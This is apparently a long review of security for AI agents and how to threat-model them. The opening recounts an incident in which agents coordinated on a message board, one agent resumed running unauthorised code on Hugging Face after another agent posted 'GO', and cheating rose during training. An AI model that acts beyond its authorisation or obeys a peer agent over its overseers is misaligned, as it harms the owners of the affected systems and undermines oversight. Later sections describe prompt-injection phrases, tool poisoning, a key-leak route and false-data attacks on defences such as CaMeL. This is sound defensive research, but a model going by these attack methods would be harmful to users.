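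Messages on the board also changed what individual agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. The message worked much like a planted instruction, although it came from an agent with no authority to give permission. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. The triple identifies the channel, but tests are needed to show how often agents obey messages sent through it.

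A list of writers also cannot explain why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. It also found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) had failed as much as security. A threat model that simply assumes a hostile agent would not lead anyone to repair the impossible tasks or change the training, though both changes might prevent attacks that access controls can only contain.

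The triples also omit who must act on a warning. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to a later test in which agents were using the package store in the same way, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. A team could add a column to its list for the person who receives the alert and has the authority to stop the agent.

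### The problem of hindsight

Every route in these cases looks obvious on a diagram drawn afterwards. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary from the same day says that they "should have", but both were written with hindsight. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident", which suggests that it was not a threat people routinely listed.

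One way to limit hindsight bias is to judge a team only by information available before the attack. That information supported the general triples, because people had already used links and images to steal data from other AI products, Aikido Security had described Cline's misconfiguration, and OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board. It gave much less reason to expect a team to think of the Teams service or the shared build cache, so the exact channels were harder to foresee than the writers.

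A team can allow for this by describing the channel generally, such as "any component that the agent can reach and that can contact the outside". For Copilot, that description would have covered the Teams service without anyone having to know about it in advance. The team would also have had to check every other approved domain, and most of those checks might have found nothing.

Incident reports leave out those fruitless checks because they cover only the route that worked. A fair way to judge whether a team should have found a route would be to give reviewers the pre-attack design without the incident report and count everything they flag.

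## What measurements across many deployed agents show

Audits and incident reports cover cases that somebody chose to write up, so researchers have to count faults across many systems to learn which are common. Several teams have done this, using the published security fixes of one popular agent, thousands of MCP servers and more than a billion web addresses.

### ClawAudit and its three questions

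OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, runs on the user's computer and can access their files, command line, browser and messaging accounts. For *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built ClawAudit, a tool that searches OpenClaw's source code for faults in the harness, which they call the runtime.

They started with a data-flow diagram and found three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools and skills (add-on packages of instructions and code), and where it contacts the network. At each boundary they asked:

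- What attacker-controlled data crosses here?
- What privileged operation follows?
- Which component mediates between the two?

In one published OpenClaw fault, the harness copied the name of its working folder into the system prompt. An attacker can control that name, which can contain line breaks and invisible characters. The model then treats the name as a trusted instruction. The missing check belongs in the mediating component, which is the code that builds the prompt.

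The first two questions largely overlap with a triple, but they don't cover who wrote the data or what that person could do alone. The third question identifies where in the code an engineer should make the repair, which a triple doesn't include.

Zhang and colleagues then applied STRIDE at each boundary. They dropped repudiation, which concerns logs, and most denial of service, which is visible only while a program runs. They split tampering in two, because a check that protects the prompt does nothing for the values passed to a tool. This gave five fault categories, each with its own, narrower boundary in the code:

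| Fault category | What the code should check at the boundary | Semgrep rules | CodeQL rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Whether text is safe to put among trusted instructions or in memory | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Whether a value is safe to pass to a command or a skill | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Whether an action stays within its sandbox, folder and size limit | 14 | 12 |
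| Network and communication | Whether an address, log line or error message is safe to send out | 13 | 7 |
| Authentication and authorisation | Whether this caller may use this function | 9 | 4 |

Semgrep and CodeQL are static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The last two columns count the rules the team wrote for each tool. Three other Semgrep rules cover faults in web pages and fall outside the five categories.

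### Which faults OpenClaw had

OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories (public notices of a fault) between 31 January and 15 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues kept the 446 for which they had the faulty code in a language their tools could read. Their paper is inconsistent about how many advisories they recovered fixes for. The main text implies 472, but an appendix gives 365, which is fewer than the 446 they analysed.

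They assigned every advisory to one of the five categories but did not publish the totals. The numbers of rules are a poor substitute, since they show how many code patterns a category needed and not how many faults it contained. The closest available distribution is by type of weakness. The table lists the nine most common types, with the share that CodeQL detected before and after the team added its rules:

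| Weakness | Advisories | Generic CodeQL | With ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller gets around a permission check | 77 | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 31 | 16.1% | 80.6% |
| Outside text becomes part of a system command | 30 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Other faults in access control | 21 | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| The agent fetches an address that an attacker chose | 20 | 10.0% | 80.0% |
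| A permission check is missing | 18 | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| Input can use up memory or other resources | 17 | 17.6% | 88.2% |
| A list of forbidden items is incomplete | 16 | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| A link inside a permitted folder leads to a file elsewhere | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |

Faulty permission checks were therefore the most common known problem in OpenClaw's code. Planted instructions hardly appear in the table, but they could still be a serious problem. A model can obey a stranger's text even when the harness works as written, and then there may be no faulty code to report.

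### High recall, low precision

The team wrote its rules from the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 and tested them once on the 217 published later. On the later advisories, the new rules raised Semgrep's recall (the share of known faults it flags) from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Recall on the earlier advisories was similar, at 65.5% for Semgrep and 79.0% for CodeQL, so the rules do not work only on the examples used to write them. But both sets of advisories come from one project, and nobody has yet tested the rules on another agent.

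The scoring was also generous, because a fault counted as detected if the tool flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix that fault. A tool that flagged every file would therefore have scored 100%.

The results on live code therefore matter more to anyone considering ClawAudit. On the 5 June 2026 version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 code files, Semgrep with the new rules produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each tool and judged three of each to be real, a precision of 12%. An engineer who spent five minutes on each CodeQL finding would need more than 300 hours, mostly for false alarms.

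With only 50 findings checked, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. It could be lower still, because the sample was spread across the rules, and none of the sampled findings from the rules that fired most often were real faults. The reviewer counted a fault as real if the code matched the rule's pattern, without establishing whether an attacker could reach that code.

ClawAudit did worst on incomplete lists of forbidden items because code with an incomplete list looks the same as code with a complete one, and a reviewer can only tell them apart by knowing what the list should contain. Many permission faults are similar, because nobody can call the code wrong until somebody has decided who may do what. A privilege matrix and a list of triples record that decision, so they can supply the information that a pattern search lacks.

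### Faults and poisoned descriptions in MCP servers

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of MCP servers, examined 1,899 open-source servers with a general code checker and a scanner made for MCP. It found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Only three of the eight kinds of vulnerability it identified overlapped with those of traditional software, so a team that ran only its usual code checker would have missed most of these kinds.

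*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested running servers instead of source code. Scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, and Padilla sent test requests to 414 of them. The tests flagged 47 servers (11%) for tool poisoning and 38 (9%) for letting outside text into system commands. After a manual review, Padilla reported 68 faults of all kinds to the servers' maintainers. The counts by type add up to far more than 68, so they are better treated as possible faults than as confirmed ones.

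Hasan and colleagues examined published code, while Padilla examined servers that anyone could contact, and the two used different detectors. The rise from 5.5% to 11% therefore does not mean that tool poisoning doubled in a year.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access to an account. Some of these servers required a key or a fixed token instead, so the share open to anyone is smaller. In one scan, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Any stranger can call the tools on those servers directly, without first having to persuade a model to do it.

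Scans don't show how many people these faults endanger, because they count an abandoned server the same as a popular one. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's scan, 193 were gone three days later.

Collections of known vulnerabilities have their own biases. A search of the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 returned 116 entries, but only 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers, according to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled 24 validated cases, of which 14 (58%) were rated critical, compared with only 12 (3%) of OpenClaw's 446 advisories. MCP servers may be more dangerous because they often have privileged access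 to files and databases, as *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* suggests. But people may also be more likely to record a fault in somebody else's server when it is severe, while OpenClaw's developers published hundreds of less severe ones.

The evidence on skills is thinner. Zhang and colleagues cite Koi Security's count of 341 malicious skills for OpenClaw and a report by the security company Snyk, whose headline figure is that 36% of skills contain malware or prompt injection. Koi Security's count is given without a rate. Snyk's figure combines two different problems, and the company has an interest in the result because it offers a scanner for skills.

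### Measured surplus of permissions

When a user approves a call to an MCP server on her own computer, the server's program usually runs with all her file permissions, whatever the tool's description promises. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tools can be made to go beyond their descriptions. A tool has a surplus if an attacker who influences the values passed to it can cause any file operation that its description and setup don't justify. A privilege matrix is supposed to expose this gap between effective and intended permissions.

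Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks versions of a project's files, had such a gap. Its `git_add` tool, which marks files for the next version, did not check that a file belonged to the project. A planted instruction could therefore lead an agent to mark the user's private login key and then display it with another of the server's tools, which would put the key in the context window. The user might approve both calls, since each looks like routine work on the project. Anthropic has since fixed the fault.

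The scan narrowed in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Servers that the team could run and classify | 4,806 |
| Of these, servers able to use files although their main purpose is something else | 787 (16.4%) |
| Servers with results from static analysis | 4,292 |
| Of these, servers with at least one suspected fault | 2,818 (65.7%) |
| Cases confirmed by running the tool | 150 |

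The 16.4% is only a rough signal, because a server that stores an agent's memory has a good reason to write files. The 65.7% figure covers suspected cases. To confirm the 150 cases, the team placed a fake password outside the folder the tool should need. They confirmed a case only if the tool disclosed the password or had a similar unwanted effect, a sandbox limited to the proper folder stopped it, and the tool still did its normal job inside that sandbox.

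Dividing the 150 cases by the number of servers would not give a rate, because each case is one tool tested against one set of limits, and the team tested only selected candidates. The team also used a language model to draft the limits and did not measure how often the drafts were right.

Of the faults suspected from static analysis, 61.6% involved flawed checks and 36.4% involved missing ones. But of the 150 confirmed cases, only 38 required getting past an existing check, and an ordinary, undisguised file path was enough in 144. A company that planned its repairs from the static results alone might spend its time improving weak checks when many tools had none.

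These tests check whether controls are enforced once an agent makes a harmful tool call. They assume that an attacker has already persuaded the agent to make the call, so they don't measure how likely that is.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. After discarding tutorials, news articles and other pages that merely discussed such attacks, they were left with 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

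They also recorded who had put the text there, which is what a threat model needs to know:

| Writer | Instructions | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Users account for 81 of the 285 sites, or 28%, even though their figure in the first column is small. An operator can put the same text on thousands of pages at once, whereas a commenter usually affects only one or two. A team that trusted pages from reputable operators would still need to treat the comments on those pages as a separate input surface.

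Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 instructions by purpose, including about 3,300 they had added from two search engines for internet-connected machines. More than half (8,894) were meant to disrupt the AI system, typically by telling it to produce nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to make it reveal that it was a bot. Only 13, on 10 sites, were meant to obtain secrets or a system prompt. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate of obedience was 8%, for smaller models reading a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the model also received the page's structure.

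Google published a similar study of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, advice to AI systems on summarising a page, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep agents away. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025.

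Google also repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen instructions or several thousand. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. These traps may be becoming more common, but they were still very rare in the October collection.

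Both searches miss attacks written in unusual words. A search for typical phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email. Common Crawl contains no inboxes, calendars or private messages, and leaves out most social media. The rate on public pages is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the online shop's support agent, which reads whatever strangers type into a form.

### How the counts compare with the published audits

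The counts support two of the main findings from the audits. All three detailed audits found tools with more access than the task needs, and Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 such cases in MCP servers. NCC Group concluded that the worst flaws lie in the ordinary software around the model, and OpenClaw's advisories mostly describe flaws of that kind. Many of these flaws need no planted instruction. In one, the harness wrote an outsider's text into a log, and in another it put a private web address into an error message, much as the application in SRLabs' case revealed an administrator's password.

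Audits and web searches measure different things about prompt injection. The auditors wrote attacks for a particular agent and kept trying until some worked, which they managed in every product they described. The web searches counted attacks that other people had already published for any agent that came along, and Google found few serious attempts. A low count is little evidence of how a product would fare against somebody who had chosen it as a target.

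None of these studies show how often attackers have exploited the faults counted. Tests by Padilla and by Huang and colleagues showed that some faults can be exploited, which static analysis cannot show, but neither study included a search for victims.

The counts also cannot be used to rank products. OpenClaw has hundreds of advisories partly because anyone can read its code and report a fault. Comet and Gemini are closed, so outsiders can test how they behave but cannot run ClawAudit on them. A closed product with few published faults may be safer, or fewer people may have been able to inspect it.

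## Experiments on whether the method finds threats and whether its remedies work

To learn whether a threat-modelling review finds threats, researchers have to give people a system to review and compare their answers with a list of the threats it contains, because counting faults in deployed agents doesn't show what a review would have found. They have done this mainly with students using STRIDE on ordinary software. Other experiments test a remedy, which is to restrict what an agent may do according to where its input came from.

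### Precision and recall

Suppose an expert lists 20 real threats to the online shop's support agent. A review team hands in 12 threats, and 9 of them are on the expert's list. The team's precision is the share of its own threats that are real, 9 out of 12 or 0.75. Its recall is the share of the real threats that it found, 9 out of 20 or 0.45. If *TP* is the number of correct threats, *FP* the number of incorrect ones and *FN* the number that the team missed, then

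precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) and recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

Here *TP* is 9, *FP* is 3 and *FN* is 11. A team can get high precision by reporting only the threats it is sure of, or high recall by reporting every threat it can think of, so neither number means much alone. Low recall is usually worse in a security review, because a missed threat stays in the product, while a false alarm wastes an engineer's time.

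Recall also depends on how complete the reference list is. If the expert and the team both missed the same five threats, the team's true recall is 9 out of 25, or 0.36.

### How much students found with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen made the first measurement of this kind in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). They studied 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. In the main part of the study, 41 of the students worked in ten teams on a system for producing digital newspapers and delivering them to subscribers. The researchers told them to assume that the system had no login checks, logs or encryption. Each team drew a data-flow diagram of all or part of the system, applied STRIDE to each element using a catalogue of threat trees, and wrote up the results.

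Two of the researchers acted as judges. They first agreed which branches of the catalogue applied to the system, then marked the reports independently. They counted a threat as correct if it matched a branch, fitted the stated assumptions and was realistic. They counted an applicable branch as missed if a team gave no example of it. The judges disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

The teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall 0.36, so most of the threats they reported were correct, but they missed almost two-thirds of the threats present. They found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up, and teams that spent longer did not find more. Results varied widely. One team found 53 of 55 threats and another found 8 of 60, while half the teams found a quarter or less.

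Scandariato and colleagues looked in the two categories with the most omissions for threats that every team had forgotten, and saw no pattern. The students seemed overwhelmed by the length of the checklist. The lack of a pattern is mildly encouraging, because a second team might find some of what the first one missed. If two teams each found a random 36% of the threats, together they would find 1 − 0.64², or 59%. Real teams would probably do worse, since some threats are easier for everybody to see.

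The students also did not seem to realise how much they had missed. A team that has worked through a checklist and produced a long, mostly correct list may well think it has finished.

In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and permission checks. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 before. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31 and the rate was 0.5 threats per hour. This is weak evidence that the earlier results hold for a more finished system, because there were only four teams and one judge.

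### Elements or interactions

Tuma and Scandariato ran a larger trial for *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, reprinted as a chapter of Tuma's *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021). They randomly assigned 110 master's students to 27 teams, of which 14 used STRIDE per element and 13 used STRIDE per interaction. In a four-hour supervised session, every team analysed a home-monitoring system in which sensors and cameras report to a gateway and the owner receives alerts through a cloud service.

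Each team drew its own diagram, so Tuma prepared a separate reference list of threats for each. She counted a reported threat as correct only if it was in the right place and the right STRIDE category, affected something of value, and came with a plausible attacker and a realistic attack. She left out duplicates, which made up about 30% of the threats the teams reported.

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all of whom worked in pairs. They did not count missed threats, so they could not calculate recall.

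| Study | Variant | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | Per element | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | Per element | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per interaction | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 |
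| Mbaka and Tuma | Per element | 12 | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per interaction | 10 | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 |

The last column is misleading because Scandariato and colleagues counted every team member's hours, while the two later experiments timed each team as a whole. Dividing the later figures by team size gives roughly 1.1 and 0.8 correct threats per person-hour for the 2018 trial, and 1.3 and 1.8 for the replication. On that basis, no group has averaged much more than two correct threats per person-hour.

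Of the three main comparisons in the 2018 trial, only the difference in recall (0.62 against 0.49) was statistically significant, and it favoured the simpler method. This is weak evidence against the argument that reviewers of agents should look at more than one component at a time. Some of the gap came from denial-of-service threats, to which the per-interaction chart gives less weight. The teams working per interaction also drew slightly larger diagrams, which may have given them more threats to miss. In the replication, the per-interaction teams were slightly ahead on precision and speed, though not significantly, so neither variant is reliably better.

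Neither group was practising the skill that the triples require, which is to follow a stranger's text through the whole agent.

### From students and ordinary software to agents

Using students is probably not the largest problem. In the two automotive case studies, Tuma and colleagues found that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of results. Fifteen participants are too few to be sure, but professionals would have to do far better than students to raise recall from 0.36 to a level that a company could rely on.

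More worryingly, student teams in both the 2018 trial and the replication reported fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other types. This is partly because STRIDE's chart applies elevation of privilege only to processes. But a planted instruction that causes an agent to issue a refund is an elevation of privilege, so people have had little success finding threats in the category that matters most for agents.

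In the 2018 trial, students were also better at finding threats to data that crossed a trust boundary, and made more false reports about processes and data stores. A similar team might examine the support agent's web form carefully but misjudge the data the agent reads back from its memory store.

The reference lists limit the comparison further. Scandariato and colleagues measured recall against a catalogue of threats to conventional software, which had no category for text that changes which function a program calls next. A team could reach a recall of 1.0 and still miss every instruction planted in an agent's input. The results therefore show how thoroughly people work through a checklist, but not how well they trace text to its writer. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured precision and recall for human reviewers of an AI agent.

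### Automated threat modelling

Software ought to help with recall in particular, because a program can work through a long checklist without fatigue, but published tests of threat-modelling tools for agents don't show whether it does.

Bandara and colleagues reserved a sixth of their roughly 1,200 records for testing ASTRIDE, the system that reads a diagram as an image. They could have used these 200 or so labelled diagrams to count how many threats the software found and how many it reported falsely, but they don't report precision or recall. Instead, they show that the models' loss, a measure of the gap between a model's predictions and the correct text, fell during training. Loss stayed higher on diagrams outside the training set than on those inside it, which they acknowledge is a sign of overfitting.

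The ASTRIDE paper also prints examples of the models' answers before and after training. One model at first reported only a prompt injection, and afterwards added poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. The longer answer looks better, but the researchers chose and judged the examples themselves. They mention expert annotations at one point, yet they describe the records as automatically generated and identify no expert. They published no count to support their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

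TITO reads source code instead of diagrams. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a TITO scan of one agent that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scan took about three seconds and listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. Leath and Huang present the agent as real but call it "representative" and don't name it, so nobody else can check the result.

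The most serious finding is that the agent sends its OpenAI key in a web request to an outside address. Programs normally identify themselves to a model's supplier this way, so the finding may be a false alarm if the address belongs to OpenAI. In the next finding, which is more useful, TITO traced the user's text into the model and the model's output into the tools, and found no permission check in between. A triple describes this path, although Leath and Huang start it with the person in the chat. The agent also browses the web, so the author of any page it opens should be on the list of writers.

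Leath and Huang scanned dozens of projects with TITO and report that every agent with tools had critical findings. They regard this as a property of such agents. It also means a buyer can't use a critical finding from TITO to tell a carefully restricted agent from a carelessly restricted one. Only the tool's makers judged its findings, and they had no independent list of faults to compare with its output.

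TITO may be more useful for updating a threat model than for writing one. It can compare two versions of the code and report only the threats a change introduces, so a developer who adds a tool sees what that tool exposes. This would suit a team that already has a reviewed list of triples, but treating the first scan as that list would be risky.

Other tools use a language model to write the threat model. Bandara and colleagues mention ThreatModeling-LLM for banking systems, PILLAR for privacy threats, and Auspex, which puts experienced analysts' methods into the prompt. They compare features such as whether a tool can read images, but not how many threats each tool finds. Recall could be measured for ClawAudit, a tool for agents, by checking it against hundreds of published OpenClaw faults, but it looks for faults in code and does not produce a threat model.

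### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Even if a review finds the right triples, restricting the agent may not stop the attacks. Two research systems from 2025 test a strong form of restriction, in which the system records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide what the agent may do with it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL. Suppose a staff member at the shop asks CaMeL to find the order mentioned in a ticket and tell the customer when the parcel will arrive.

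1. A planning model reads the staff member's request, but not the ticket, and writes a short program. The program fetches the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the order and sends a reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps the ticket's text in a variable.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the ticket and returns the order number. It has no tools, so an instruction in the ticket cannot make it act.
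4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits these labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy, and refuses the call if the policy forbids it.

The ticket's author can influence the order number but cannot add a refund, because the planning model finished writing the program before the ticket was opened.

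### How FIDES labels what the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which stays closer to the usual agent loop. Its planner chooses one action at a time and can take earlier results into account. Every result carries an integrity label, which shows whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which shows who may read it. In Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, the confidentiality label can be a category such as "public" or a list of names.

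When the agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y* into a new one *z*, the labels combine cautiously:

integrity(*z*) = min { integrity(*x*), integrity(*y*) }

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The first line restates the least-trusted-input rule, and the second protects secrets. If Maria and the staff may read her order, but only the staff may read an internal note about her, then only the staff may read a reply that draws on both. A policy can therefore stop the agent from emailing that reply to Maria.

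FIDES can hide untrusted results from the planner so that one ticket doesn't lower the integrity of everything after it. The planner receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without the contents entering its context window, so the context stays trusted.

The two parts of these designs, the protected plan and the labels, stop different attacks. Applied to the shop, they would work roughly like this:

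| What the ticket's author tries | Does a plan written in advance stop it? | Can labels and a policy stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction to issue a refund | Yes, if the plan contains no refund | Yes, if refunds require a trusted source |
| Giving somebody else's order number | No | Only if the number must come from staff or a verified login |
| Claiming falsely that a parcel was lost, when the plan refunds lost parcels | No | Only if the system also tracks which data influenced the decision |
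| Asking for a refund when the staff member has told the agent to do whatever the ticket says | No | Yes, but the policy also blocks what the staff member asked for |

The third row concerns an implicit flow. The program may take the order number and the amount from trusted sources, so both are labelled as trusted, even though it issues the refund only because of text in the ticket. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks this kind of influence, but it also refuses more calls.

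### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, which simulates workplace chat, a cloud drive, email, banking and travel bookings. Attack success is the share of planted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, written by FIDES's developers, reports that FIDES performed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely, "with a modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected systems. Independent tests of CaMeL in 2026 showed a less favourable effect on utility.

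In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but its utility collapsed. With the policies off, some injections succeeded. Two of those attacks used a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which could carry out any instruction in the file. Plan and data were still formally separate, but the file's contents now determined what the program did.

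*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for each defence, tested the defences CaMeL and DRIFT with several smaller or older models. The attack success rate was generally a few per cent or less. The agents completed between about a quarter and two-thirds of ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the defence. A company would therefore have to measure how much a defence reduces task completion with the model it plans to use, since a result from another model could be far off.

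The least favourable result for CaMeL comes from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), which tested seven defences with GPT-5.2. The attacker in these tests plants false data instead of an instruction, so the agent does the requested task with false details.

| Defence | Attack success with planted false data |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without CaMeL | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
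| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% |

CaMeL halved the attack success rate, but almost a quarter of the attacks still worked. Attacks could make the quarantined model misread where one item of data ended and the next began, so that it returned the wrong value. Adding policies made little difference, probably because a false value from a ticket has the same label as a true one. The label records who supplied the value, so a policy that accepts order numbers from tickets will also accept wrong ones.

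These results are broadly consistent. Keeping outsiders' text away from the planner works well against planted instructions, which is what most earlier tests measured. It works much less well when an outsider is supposed to supply the data and supplies false data. The reviewer's list would still include the triple for the second attack, since the ticket's author can influence which record the agent opens, but preventing the attack requires checking the value, for example by matching the order to a verified customer.

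Some of the remaining successful attacks may also reflect the benchmark more than the defence. Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. *The LLMbda Calculus* traces one to a hotel review, which the agent quoted word for word. AgentDojo counted the planted text in the answer as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had written. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four independently built systems fail on the same few cases, which suggests a limit of the whole approach. Labels can show that a stranger wrote the document a user told the agent to follow, but not whether the user would have agreed with what it says.

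### What the policies depend on

Defending an agent is also easier in a benchmark than in a company. The benchmark's designers know every tool and every place where an attacker can plant text, so they can label all the data and write policies to match. A company has to find these tools and places itself. If it doesn't notice that an attacker can plant text in a tool's description, it won't label the description as untrusted, and the interpreter will enforce the wrong policy even when it works correctly.

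The policies need much the same information as a list of triples. For each tool, somebody has to decide which writers may supply the recipient, the amount or the order number. CaMeL and FIDES can then enforce those decisions more reliably than a model can. Their reliance on these decisions is probably the best argument for combining the review with the defence, though none of the experiments tested the combination.

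There is little public evidence that any widely used agent enforces such labels by default. Microsoft calls information-flow control "a promising path" towards secure autonomous agents, which is a weaker claim than that its products depend on it. Agents complete fewer tasks when they enforce labels, which would explain some hesitation. A supplier can also adopt parts of the design, such as fixing a payment's recipient before the agent reads any mail, without rebuilding the agent.

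### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared reviews of the same agent with and without a writer-by-action matrix and scored them against known faults. Such an experiment could take most of its design from the student trials. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give everyone the same agent, documents and number of hours. One group would use a data-flow diagram and STRIDE, and the other would use the matrix as well. Judges who did not know which group had written each report would measure precision, recall and correct threats per person-hour.

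It would have to be larger than the earlier trials. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, recall varied between teams with a standard deviation of 0.25. If it varied as much here, the number of teams needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20, at the usual 5% significance level, would be about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.20² ≈ 25.

With pairs of reviewers, that means about 100 people. A smaller difference would take many more.

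Choosing the faults would be harder than finding the people. Published faults are realistic, but reviewers may have read about them. Researchers can plant new ones and confirm each by sending a forbidden request straight to the harness, but people who like the matrix might plant the faults it is good at finding. Somebody who doesn't know the method could plant them instead. The set should also include faults that triples tend to miss, such as a duplicate refund or an error page that reveals a password, because filling in a matrix leaves less time to look for those.

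A second stage could connect the two questions, which researchers have so far studied separately. Engineers would restrict one copy of the agent based only on the first group's findings and another copy based only on the second group's. Testers would then attack both copies and count the ordinary tasks each could still complete.
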